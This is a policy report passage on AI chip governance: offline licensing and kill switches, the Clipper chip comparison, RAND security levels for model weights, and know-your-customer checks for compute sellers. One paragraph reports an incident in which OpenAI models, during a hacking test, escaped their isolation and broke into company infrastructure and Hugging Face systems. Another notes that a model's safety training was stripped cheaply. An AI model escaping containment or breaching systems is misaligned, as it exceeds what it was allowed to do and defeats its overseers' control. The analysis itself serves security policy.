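The box around a chip can be tamper-evident, so that opening it leaves marks an inspector can find, or it can respond to tampering by wiping the secrets stored inside and disabling the chip. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell sealed security devices with the highest US government rating for tamper protection. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, though someone did break an older IBM one. But these devices protect small cryptographic processors, which give off much less heat than AI chips, so nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras would be easier to adapt. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but it would be hard to break thousands of seals in one data centre unnoticed.

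| Function | Already in commercial products | Still to design | Proponents' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence in firmware | Signed firmware and a block on old versions | The licence check, the meter and the record of used licences | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version (Petrie) |
| Offline licence in hardware | Hardware keys and security modules | Protection against an owner with physical access | 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) |
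| Limit on linking chips | Fast links within a group | The limit itself | No date; Ansari calls on-chip versions speculative |
| Usage reports through FlexHEG | Activity counters and signed software records | A trusted processor, and reports that cover thousands of chips | 2 to 4 years if the parts fit existing servers, otherwise 3.7 to 7.9 (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Seals, cameras and small sealed devices | A version for hot chips that need maintenance | 1 to 3 years and at least 2 to 10 person-years (Petrie and Aarne) |

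Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole FlexHEG research effort, including the enclosure, would cost $10 million to $100 million. The hardware could cost far more than the research. Their rough guess is that adding 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a data centre would be a significant burden in normal circumstances. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100 million to $200 million.

### Why engineers disagree about feasibility

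CNAS says that much of what on-chip governance needs is "already widely deployed". For example, iPhones refuse unauthorised apps, and Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. Ansari, who works in computing and engineering at the University of Chester, is more sceptical. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari classed software location checks as near-term, and hardware off-switches and on-chip metering as still requiring research and development. Where other researchers disagreed about a mechanism's readiness, Ansari took the more cautious view, so the ratings are somewhat pessimistic.

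The two sides agree on most of the facts. CNAS also says that companies didn't design the existing features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The two sides disagree more about whether hardening those features is a moderate extension of existing products or a research problem with an uncertain outcome.

How well these limits resist tampering depends partly on the attacker. Ansari thinks existing techniques could in principle stop companies that try to dodge the rules through software. A well-funded criminal group could do more, such as disturb a chip's voltage as it checks a signature. A state laboratory could edit individual circuits, but doing that to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive, so a state would do better to plant a flaw during design or manufacture.

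A breakable licence can still deter smugglers if breaking it costs enough to make smuggling unprofitable. If a chip sells for $30,000, a licence that a workshop can unlock for $2,000 adds little to a smuggler's costs, but most smugglers will give up if unlocking costs $40,000. The cost of unlocking therefore matters more than whether it is possible, but nobody has published a reliable figure for that cost.

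Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for one of Petrie's security blocks once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The criticism is reasonable, but even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5 percent of an H100. The more serious problem is that nobody has built a chip like this and tested it against attacks.

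Outsiders can't easily build a licensing prototype on an Nvidia chip. The small team that located an H100 used ordinary software, but the chip won't load a firmware licence unless Nvidia has signed it. The absence of a prototype is therefore weak evidence that licensing is hard. Researchers have built related demonstrations. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a startup, used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a notice from CNAS (January 2024). Petrie and Aarne also mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. Neither demonstration shows that a licence would withstand tampering by a smuggler with a laboratory.

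The optimistic estimates come from a small group of people. James Petrie wrote or co-wrote both licensing designs and both FlexHEG reports, and Onni Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report and both FlexHEG reports. They are candid about weaknesses, but their estimates shouldn't be treated as independent of each other.

Firmware licensing and embedded off-switches have detailed designs, so they are feasible in the weakest sense. The limit on linking chips does not yet have a detailed design. Even a good design would take years to have an effect, because old chips stay useful. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years for chipmakers to change their designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. If Nvidia started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones some time between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari worries that by then chip manufacturing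 may have spread to more countries, leaving the United States and its allies with less power to insist on such features.

### The fear of a kill switch

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted its export restrictions on the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that the regulator wanted to know whether the chip had a backdoor, and that Nvidia denied it. APH Networks' *Nvidia says its chips don’t have backdoors* dates the meeting to the week before Nvidia published a longer answer in August.

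In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber Jr. wrote that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also pointed out that Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a false shutdown could be dangerous.

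Nvidia was also addressing Washington. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that the Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, left open the possibility of remote kill switches. The Act's June 2026 text does not direct the Commerce Department to require them.

Advocates of licensing reply that they don't want anything secret. CNAS says on-chip governance needs no hidden monitoring or insecure backdoor. It would apply mainly to data-centre chips, so most radar and medical scanners would be unaffected. FlexHEG's designers want to publish the whole design so that outsiders can inspect it, and to isolate the self-destruct mechanism so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

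Telling buyers about the mechanism addresses secrecy but not control. A regulator can still turn the chips off by no longer issuing licences, though more slowly than with a button. Petrie calls the hardware version an "off-switch". FlexHEG chips might also stop working unless they install an update about every three months. To a buyer, these are kill switches with a timer, even if they are documented.

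Reber's security argument is strongest on the signing keys. Thousands of security blocks make it harder for a thief to unlock a chip, but they all depend on licences from the same authority. Petrie warns that anyone who stole the keys could unlock every chip, and anyone who destroyed all copies of the keys could permanently disable the chips. He suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign. If two of three regulators must sign, a thief needs two keys, but any two regulators can stop every chip by refusing to sign.

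Chip buyers already depend on the secret key Nvidia uses to sign its firmware, but they can usually refuse an update they distrust and keep using the old version. A licence removes that choice, which is a bigger change than advocates of licences tend to admit.

Foreign governments have another reason to object, which is that the United States dominates AI chip design and, if chips could be disabled remotely, could threaten to shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Ansari thinks better engineering can't remove this objection and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, can't remotely switch off anyone's reactors. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out how the body giving that approval would operate.

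Nvidia has since weakened its own position a little. In 2025 Reber defended optional, customer-controlled software as an acceptable alternative to hardware controls. Nvidia's November order will make location software mandatory for foreign neoclouds, although that software isn't a kill switch.

### How far the Clipper chip comparison holds

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed to encrypt telephone calls and the government announced in 1993. Each chip had its own key, and the government planned to split a copy of it between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to calls. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts couldn't freely check it.

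In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw in Clipper, the US government's phone encryption chip. Every call carried a block of data that let investigators identify the right key, but the chip protected that block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user who tried about 65,000 forged blocks could expect to find one that the other phone would accept but that was useless to the government. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

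Reber says researchers found flaws in the Clipper chip that could let malicious parties tamper with the system. The flaw Blaze found mainly helped users escape government access and didn't let criminals listen in. For chip licensing, Clipper therefore supports Ansari's doubts better than Reber's warning about hackers, because a chip's owner has the device and plenty of time, and needs to find only one easy workaround.

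The comparison is weaker on privacy. Clipper was designed to let the government listen to private conversations, whereas an offline licence alone reveals nothing about what the chip computes. But licensing creates a risk of shutdown that Clipper did not, and for a hospital or bank that rents AI chips, a shutdown may be worse than being spied on.

Of the lessons from Clipper, the commercial one applies best to AI chips. Clipper was voluntary, and the government hoped its own purchases would create a market. But customers could encrypt their calls and messages without giving anyone a spare key, so they had no reason to choose the weaker product. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives now because Huawei is well behind Nvidia, but they would still prefer an equally good chip without an off-switch.

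### Why build it before anyone asks?

A chipmaker that adds licensing on its own pays for the engineering, and its customers get a product that somebody else can turn off. Most of the benefit goes to people other than the chipmaker and its customers. The blogger struct (2024) compares these controls to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films, and customers don't buy films for their copy protection either.

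Chipmakers sometimes limit their own products when it is profitable. Intel On Demand lets customers pay to unlock functions in server processors they already own. RAND cites it as a commercial product similar to offline licensing, in which an unlicensed chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance. Customers also want trusted execution environments, because these protect private data and models from the people who run the data centre. Petrie and colleagues expect this demand to pay for much of the groundwork. It may well do so for usage reports, but keeping data private does not require a foreign regulator's permission to run a chip.

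The most plausible incentive is market access. CNAS proposed in 2024 that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers easier exports if they built specified security features, for instance by relaxing its presumption against licences for lower-risk customers in China. In a December 2024 primer, CNAS suggested exempting chips with such features from new restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting less-trusted countries buy more chips if the extra ones have a "High Security" certificate. Under a deal like this, a chipmaker could gain billions of dollars in sales from a feature that costs tens of millions to develop.

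But the US government has already allowed many of the exports it could have offered in return for building these features into chips. Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20 in China without building a licence system, and the government later allowed case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200. A company has no commercial reason to include an off-switch if it can make the sale without one. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 might have created a market for these features, because it would have required strict security at some foreign data centres that ran controlled models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

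Building the features early could also prompt governments to require them. CNAS presents it as an advantage that governments could require the features now and leave them unused until needed. A foreign buyer could reasonably see that as a threat.

A rule requiring all American chipmakers to build in a licence check would stop AMD from advertising chips without one against Nvidia chips that had one. But it wouldn't bind Huawei, and neither the rule nor lower development costs would make a foreign ministry trust an American regulator with its data centres.

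## Protecting model weights against theft by states

A government that can't get enough AI chips to train a leading model could steal a finished one. Running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, said that Palisade, the research group he runs, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

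### Attackers, methods and levels

For the 2024 report, Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or finding a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights. A spy service can also bribe an engineer, get its own candidate hired, or send armed men. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

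RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each. Reaching a level means that attackers in that class would probably fail to steal the weights, and the measures listed under it are the experts' best guess at what that requires.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
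| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, a log of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Copy-resistant access to weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
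| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but within reach of at least one of the two stronger classes. A company that has prepared only for criminals and disloyal staff may therefore have no defence against these eight methods.

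The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Little public evidence exists to settle this, because states rarely reveal their operations and victims often take years to notice them. The two leaks of leading models that RAND could cite, from Meta and the French company Mistral, both began with copies the companies had shared with outsiders.

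### What the levels mean in practice

SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. Staff log in with physical security keys, outside reviewers test the defences, and the weights never leave the servers. Even these measures were not universal in 2025. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on SL5, said in a talk that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops (transcript in Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

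At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker may be an employee or may have taken over an employee's computer. Only a limited number of people can access the weights, and they work through software that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. The company also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and gives that team its designs and code. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others said that cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Better software would ease the conflict, since researchers who can run experiments on a model rarely need a copy of it.

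SL4 relies on hardware because state hackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. Encryption can protect weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them, and an attacker who controls the server can then read them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the server can't read. The experts strongly agreed that confidential computing was the most promising next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

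A hardware limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or a million megabytes. A thousand researchers who each receive 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at 4 bytes a token, need 0.2 megabytes a second in total. If the hardware allows no more than that, an attacker who took over the entire connection would need 58 days to send the weights out, and the researchers would notice that their answers had stopped. But a public service with a million simultaneous users needs 200 megabytes a second. At that rate, an attacker could send the weights out in less than an hour and a half.

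These invented figures help explain why the experts argued fiercely about such limits. Some said the limits would be an extremely useful defence and would barely affect legitimate work, while others said they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both groups could be right if they had different models in mind.

SL5 goes further and cuts the weights off from outside networks, except where the company needs a connection to serve customers. This still requires engineering work. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. SL3 consists largely of measures that banks, cloud companies and defence contractors already use, so missing technology doesn't explain why a company falls short of it.

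### A standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, an industry group that Thiergart co-leads, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants them to be ready to operate at that level within six months of deciding to, rather than to do so now. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of what this would require, with ten families of controls ranging from access control to supply chains. The controls are meant to defend against roughly a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

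In the draft, everything that touches the most sensitive models is on a network with no outside connection. That network contains smaller isolated zones, called "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and each occupy a single building. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, so researchers can't type commands there. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if every other defence fails. The company would still run less restricted experiments, including ones that AI models write, in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

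The buildings follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle classified information. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the walls need shielding, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Entrances have two sets of interlocking doors to stop anyone slipping in behind an employee. Two people with security clearances must be present at all times.

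The first draft covers only requirements that take years to meet, because a company can change its password rules in a day but can't easily shield a data centre that it has already built. Chips pose the same problem. Nvidia's Blackwell processors still depend on the server's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and commercial chipmakers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues say AI companies must therefore press chipmakers while a new generation is still being designed. If a design change takes one to four years, as Petrie and Aarne assumed for other chip security features, a change begun in December 2026 would arrive between late 2027 and late 2030, and the later date would miss the target.

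The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two sites against a state. If nobody can, companies that train a model across several data centres might have to carry encrypted disks between the sites, perhaps once a day. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer appear in the acknowledgements, but that does not commit either company to anything.

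### Where the companies stand

Outsiders have made differing guesses about the companies' security levels. In February 2024, Ladish put most of them between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) put every company below SL3.

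In the newest estimate, reported on 4 December 2026, two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that both companies were at SL3 or just below it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was "even fully at" SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

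Anthropic's objection is fair, since an outsider can easily miss a defence that a company keeps secret. But Faisal reports that Anthropic itself, in an August 2026 risk report, called its security for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond not good enough. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer met the standard either. That claim deserves less weight, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems and has an interest in not looking worse than they do.

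In their published frameworks, the other companies promise less than SL5, and some name no level. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. IFP also found no concrete security measures in OpenAI's commitments for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. In its 2025 framework, xAI described its security as sufficient against a motivated "non-state actor", which leaves out states. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which lets Meta decide that security costs too much.

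Companies also publish little evidence about the promises they do make, so they averaged only 17 percent on weight security in the study of the White House commitments.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test them fully. California is suing OpenAI over the incident. It did not involve the theft of weights, but the barriers inside a leading AI company failed against an attacker that was already inside, which is the situation SL3 is supposed to handle.

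The estimates probably understate how much the leading companies have improved in almost three years. They show hardly any change, but they are guesses by different people with different information. Ladish says that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. More recently, AI companies have recruited from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The attackers have improved as well. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Each security level is defined by the attackers it stops, so a company has to keep improving to stay at the same level as attackers improve.

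### Money and slower research

Nobody has published a careful estimate of what SL5 would cost an AI company. Ladish guessed about a third of the company's total budget, but said the guess was not well calibrated. IFP thinks building full-scale SL5 data centres would take tens of billions of dollars. Both want this level of security, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its cost, though advocates of a large public programme may be less inclined to look for a cheaper version.

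Companies may worry more about slower research than about the expense. Experts in the 2024 report disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that were most likely to hurt productivity and collaboration. Thiergart, who wants companies to be able to reach SL5, says that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. US security clearances take too long for these companies, and many of their technical staff are not US citizens. Their engineers also don't want to move to a data centre in the desert.

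Cost explains well why companies have not reached SL5. It explains less well why they fall short of SL3, since the measures for that level exist and the likely thieves are criminals and disloyal employees, who threaten the company's own property. In 2024 Ladish expected commercial incentives to lead companies to reach SL3, and perhaps some to reach SL4, but not SL5. If the December estimates are right, that forecast was slightly optimistic.

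Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between how the companies describe the risks of AI and what they spend on security. Faisal reports that she thinks they could do much more and should be required to. The mismatch is real, but a company can sincerely believe that a stolen model would be a disaster and still spend too little on preventing it, because others would suffer most of the harm.

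### Losses that fall on others

A company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can keep selling access to it. It has lost exclusivity, which matters a great deal if a competitor gets the model but much less if a foreign intelligence service keeps it secret. If that service uses the model to break into a power company, the people harmed have no contract with the AI developer. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, which would not change the developer's profits in peacetime.

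The same gap between private and public losses led the hypothetical company to decline a $50 million precaution. The gap should be widest at SL4 and SL5. Criminals who steal a model are likely to sell it or demand a ransom, both of which hurt the owner, while a state may use it in ways that don't harm the owner at all. A company that considers only its own losses would therefore do a fair amount to stop criminals and much less to stop states. The estimates fit that pattern, but they also fit the simpler explanation that states are harder to stop.

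### Rivals who may not follow

IFP also argues that a company that invests heavily in security will fall behind competitors that don't. Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons". If security took a third of a company's budget, the company would have a third less to spend on chips and researchers than a competitor with the same budget that spent nothing on security.

Even if a safeguard loses a company no customers, it may do little good if only that company adopts it. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework says that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless other developers adopt them too, and recommends those safeguards for the whole industry. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 49 percent. If one company cuts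 its own risk to 2 percent, that chance falls only to 37 percent, but if all three do so, it falls to 6 percent. The lone company's effort would reduce the overall risk even less if a thief could choose the easiest target.

That argument is sound, and it is also convenient for a company that would rather wait. A company whose model is clearly ahead has the most to protect. The argument is weakest for that company, because a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere.

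Companies can act on security before anyone forces them to. In late November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive said he might extend the delay (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI moved a planned change of encryption forward by several years, to 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The US National Security Agency had just warned that discoveries by AI companies threatened existing encryption.

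Neither case is about stolen weights, and a new date is only a promise. But the encryption case suggests that action is easier when the threat is public and specific, a government agency has vouched for it, and companies call for the change together. Eight large technology companies did so in that case, so none had to worry about moving alone. Warnings about weight security go back years, but companies have made no similar joint push for it.

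### Four ways to raise security

Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches that the United States could take. The strictest is a law requiring developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect these developers and run its own break-in tests, and penalties could go as far as suspending a company's operations. The researchers rate this approach highest on security and compliance and think it could defend against states, but it would also burden the industry most.

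Under a milder approach, the federal government would buy AI only from developers that pass a security review. Companies that want federal business would have a reason to comply, but the rest could ignore the scheme, and very strict rules might drive developers away. The industry could also certify its own members, whose standards would probably be practical but not very demanding. Under the lightest option, companies would regulate themselves, while the government shared intelligence and helped with penetration tests and staff vetting.

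If rivals' behaviour is a large part of the problem, the three voluntary options share a weakness, because the company most tempted to skimp on security can opt out. A law would bind every American developer whose models crossed the threshold. It would not bind foreign developers, but that matters less here than for chip exports, because a Chinese company's poor security doesn't make an American model easier to steal. An American company would still bear costs that its Chinese competitor avoids.

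OpenAI has now asked governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, which is some evidence that it had held back on security because it feared acting alone. But the request also covers companies that run or use AI, and a general duty to be secure could mean anything from SL2 upwards. A proposal that named SL4 and a date would be much better evidence.

IFP proposes that the government do part of the work itself, through a two- to three-year national "sprint", led by the White House, to develop the tools that SL5 needs. Agencies would pay for research on tamper-resistant hardware and on ways to prove that software has no exploitable flaws. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using the methods of a real state. The government would start with a small pilot data centre that runs models but doesn't train them, then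 build full-scale sites that it would own and operate with help from private partners. The same team produced this proposal and the 2024 report, so the two are not independent assessments of how much security is needed.

Thiergart suggests rewards instead, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given security level. AI companies badly want power and permits, and a reward would also compensate them for part of the benefit their security brings to others.

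Federal policy moved slightly away from protecting model weights in November 2026. The Commerce Department's new rule on remote access to chips also removed the export-control category for AI model weights, ECCN 4E091, which came from the AI Diffusion Framework, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The practical loss is small. Export licensing doesn't stop spies from stealing weights, and the government never enforced the framework, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But the new rule doesn't replace the framework's incentive to secure foreign data centres.

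### The case against SL5 now

The most obvious objection is the burden on research. A company that moved all its work into windowless rooms now would lose time, and probably staff. If careful companies slowed down and careless ones did not, the most capable models might end up with the worst security. This is a good argument against operating at SL5 today. It is a weaker argument against the Task Force's plan to build the facilities early and activate the security measures later, although shielded buildings cost money even if those measures are never used.

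Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also reduce what a thief gains. The best of them are Chinese and only some months behind the best closed models. If a free model will match a stolen one in six months, the thief gains only a six-month lead. On this view, SL5 would be a very expensive way to protect a short lead, and anyone who mainly wants a model without safeguards can already download a slightly older one.

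Thiergart replies that security would matter even if China had caught up, because a rival could sabotage a model instead of stealing it. The danger would be greatest once AI systems do most AI research, since a small setback might then become permanent. The draft SL5 standard takes the same view and is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating its research. Six months could make a large difference at that point. The argument depends on how fast automated research will be, which no one knows, but the companies' own forecasts make it hard for them to dismiss.

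An attacker can also obtain a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack methods and suggests limiting how many queries each account can make, but an attacker can open more accounts. A company that sells public access to a model can make distillation slower and easier to detect, but can hardly prevent it entirely. Keeping the weights in an isolated enclave doesn't prevent distillation if the same model also serves customers outside it.

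Research methods leak even more easily than weights, because an engineer can leave with a method memorized or reveal it at a conference. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years behind on methods needs about eight times as much computing power for the same result. Protecting methods would restrict daily work even more than protecting weights, because methods are spread across conversations, documents and people.

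Both routes still require the attacker to train a model, which takes chips. A state short of chips because of export controls would therefore gain more from finished weights than from a better training method. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query, so if a company keeps its strongest model for internal use, theft is the main route left. This makes the case for SL5 strongest for unreleased models and fairly weak for models that customers can already use.

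None of these objections justifies falling short of SL3. Open-weight models and distillation make it less worthwhile to spend billions on stopping a state, but a company still has good reason to stop a disgruntled employee from stealing the weights. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, while starting early on anything that takes years. For the leading companies, that would mean completing SL3 now and specifying the next generation of buildings and chips with SL5 in mind.

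## Customer identity checks by sellers of computing power

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced AI chips can rent them in another country, and location checks won't detect this. To detect it, the seller of the computing power has to find out who the customer is. Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, so the method is clearly feasible. But until November 2026, no US rule in force specifically required companies that rent out AI chips to use it.

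### What a check involves

When a company opens a bank account, the bank collects its name, address and registration details and compares them with official documents. It also asks who owns the company. A 2016 US Treasury rule required banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer, plus one person who controls it. The bank asks what the account is for, so that it can notice later if the payments don't fit. It keeps the records and reports suspicious activity to the government. It also reports every cash transaction above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to stay below that limit is a crime in itself.

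For AI chips, the question about ownership matters most. A startup that wants to rent 1,000 GPUs might have its office, director and bank account in Singapore, while its shares belong to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by an AI developer in Shanghai. A seller would record this customer as Singaporean if it checked only the startup's registration, but as Chinese if it traced the startup's ownership to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain.

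Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for sellers of computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government and the industry to agree on a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt ordinary cloud customers, and to adjust it as AI developed. Above the threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim intended the checks to close the gap in export controls and to give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI, whoever made them. They also pointed out that a seller can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, but not to a chip it has shipped abroad.

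### The first American attempt

The US government first became interested in cloud customers because of hackers. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an order on foreign hackers who rent American servers to attack American targets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that the order required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department asked for advice that September but did not publish a proposal until January 2024.

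By then President Biden's 2023 order on AI had given the rule a second purpose. Under the proposal, cloud companies would run a "Customer Identification Program" for foreign customers and report any whose purchases could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The checks would cover a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to run them, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared the programme to what banks had done for many years and noted that the Commerce Department could also restrict dealings with particular countries or people.

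The proposal left out the most important feature of Egan and Heim's scheme, a size threshold for identity checks. A web host renting a small server to a Canadian blogger would have had to check the blogger's identity, just as a large cloud company would for an AI developer renting 10,000 GPUs.

### What the cloud companies said

Microsoft asked the Commerce Department to remove what it called "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", as Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*. The company wanted providers to collect much less information, and only what would be most useful. The trade group BSA also asked for changes, including a narrower duty to report on foreign customers, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024).

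Smaller companies had more reason to worry about cost. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a filing on behalf of cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, points out that most of the group's members are small or medium-sized businesses. To illustrate with invented figures, a web host with 50,000 customers who each pay $10 a month would spend $250,000, or about 4 percent of a year's revenue, on basic checks at $5 each. A GPU company with 20 customers who each pay $5 million a year could spend $10,000 on a far more thorough check of each one, and the total would be $200,000, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

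Some objections concerned privacy. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, said the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customer records without legal process, and that US companies were "unlikely to overcome" the resulting hurdles. The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, warned in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the checks would threaten free speech online. The legal objection is serious because a department can't override an act of Congress by issuing a rule. But Congress could change the act, so the objection concerns who should impose the checks more than whether anyone should.

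The proposal would also have put American companies at a disadvantage. It would have applied to US providers and their resellers, so a German customer who didn't want to hand over ownership documents could have rented from a European company instead. American providers therefore had a reason to oppose the rule even if they thought the checks were sensible.

The US-China Business Council also called the checks "easily circumventable". The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a think tank, saw drawbacks in using them to deter abuse. It preferred an alternative in the proposal that would exempt providers with a good programme for deterring abuse of their services, and asked Commerce to specify what such a programme must contain.

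This objection is persuasive for hackers but much less so for large AI customers. A hacker who needs one cheap server for a weekend can use a stolen identity. A customer that rents a thousand leading chips for a year signs a contract for tens of millions of dollars, negotiates with salespeople and needs engineers to support it. It can still hide behind a shell company, but a stolen passport won't be enough. A size threshold would therefore have answered much of the complaint about evasion, as well as the complaint about cost.

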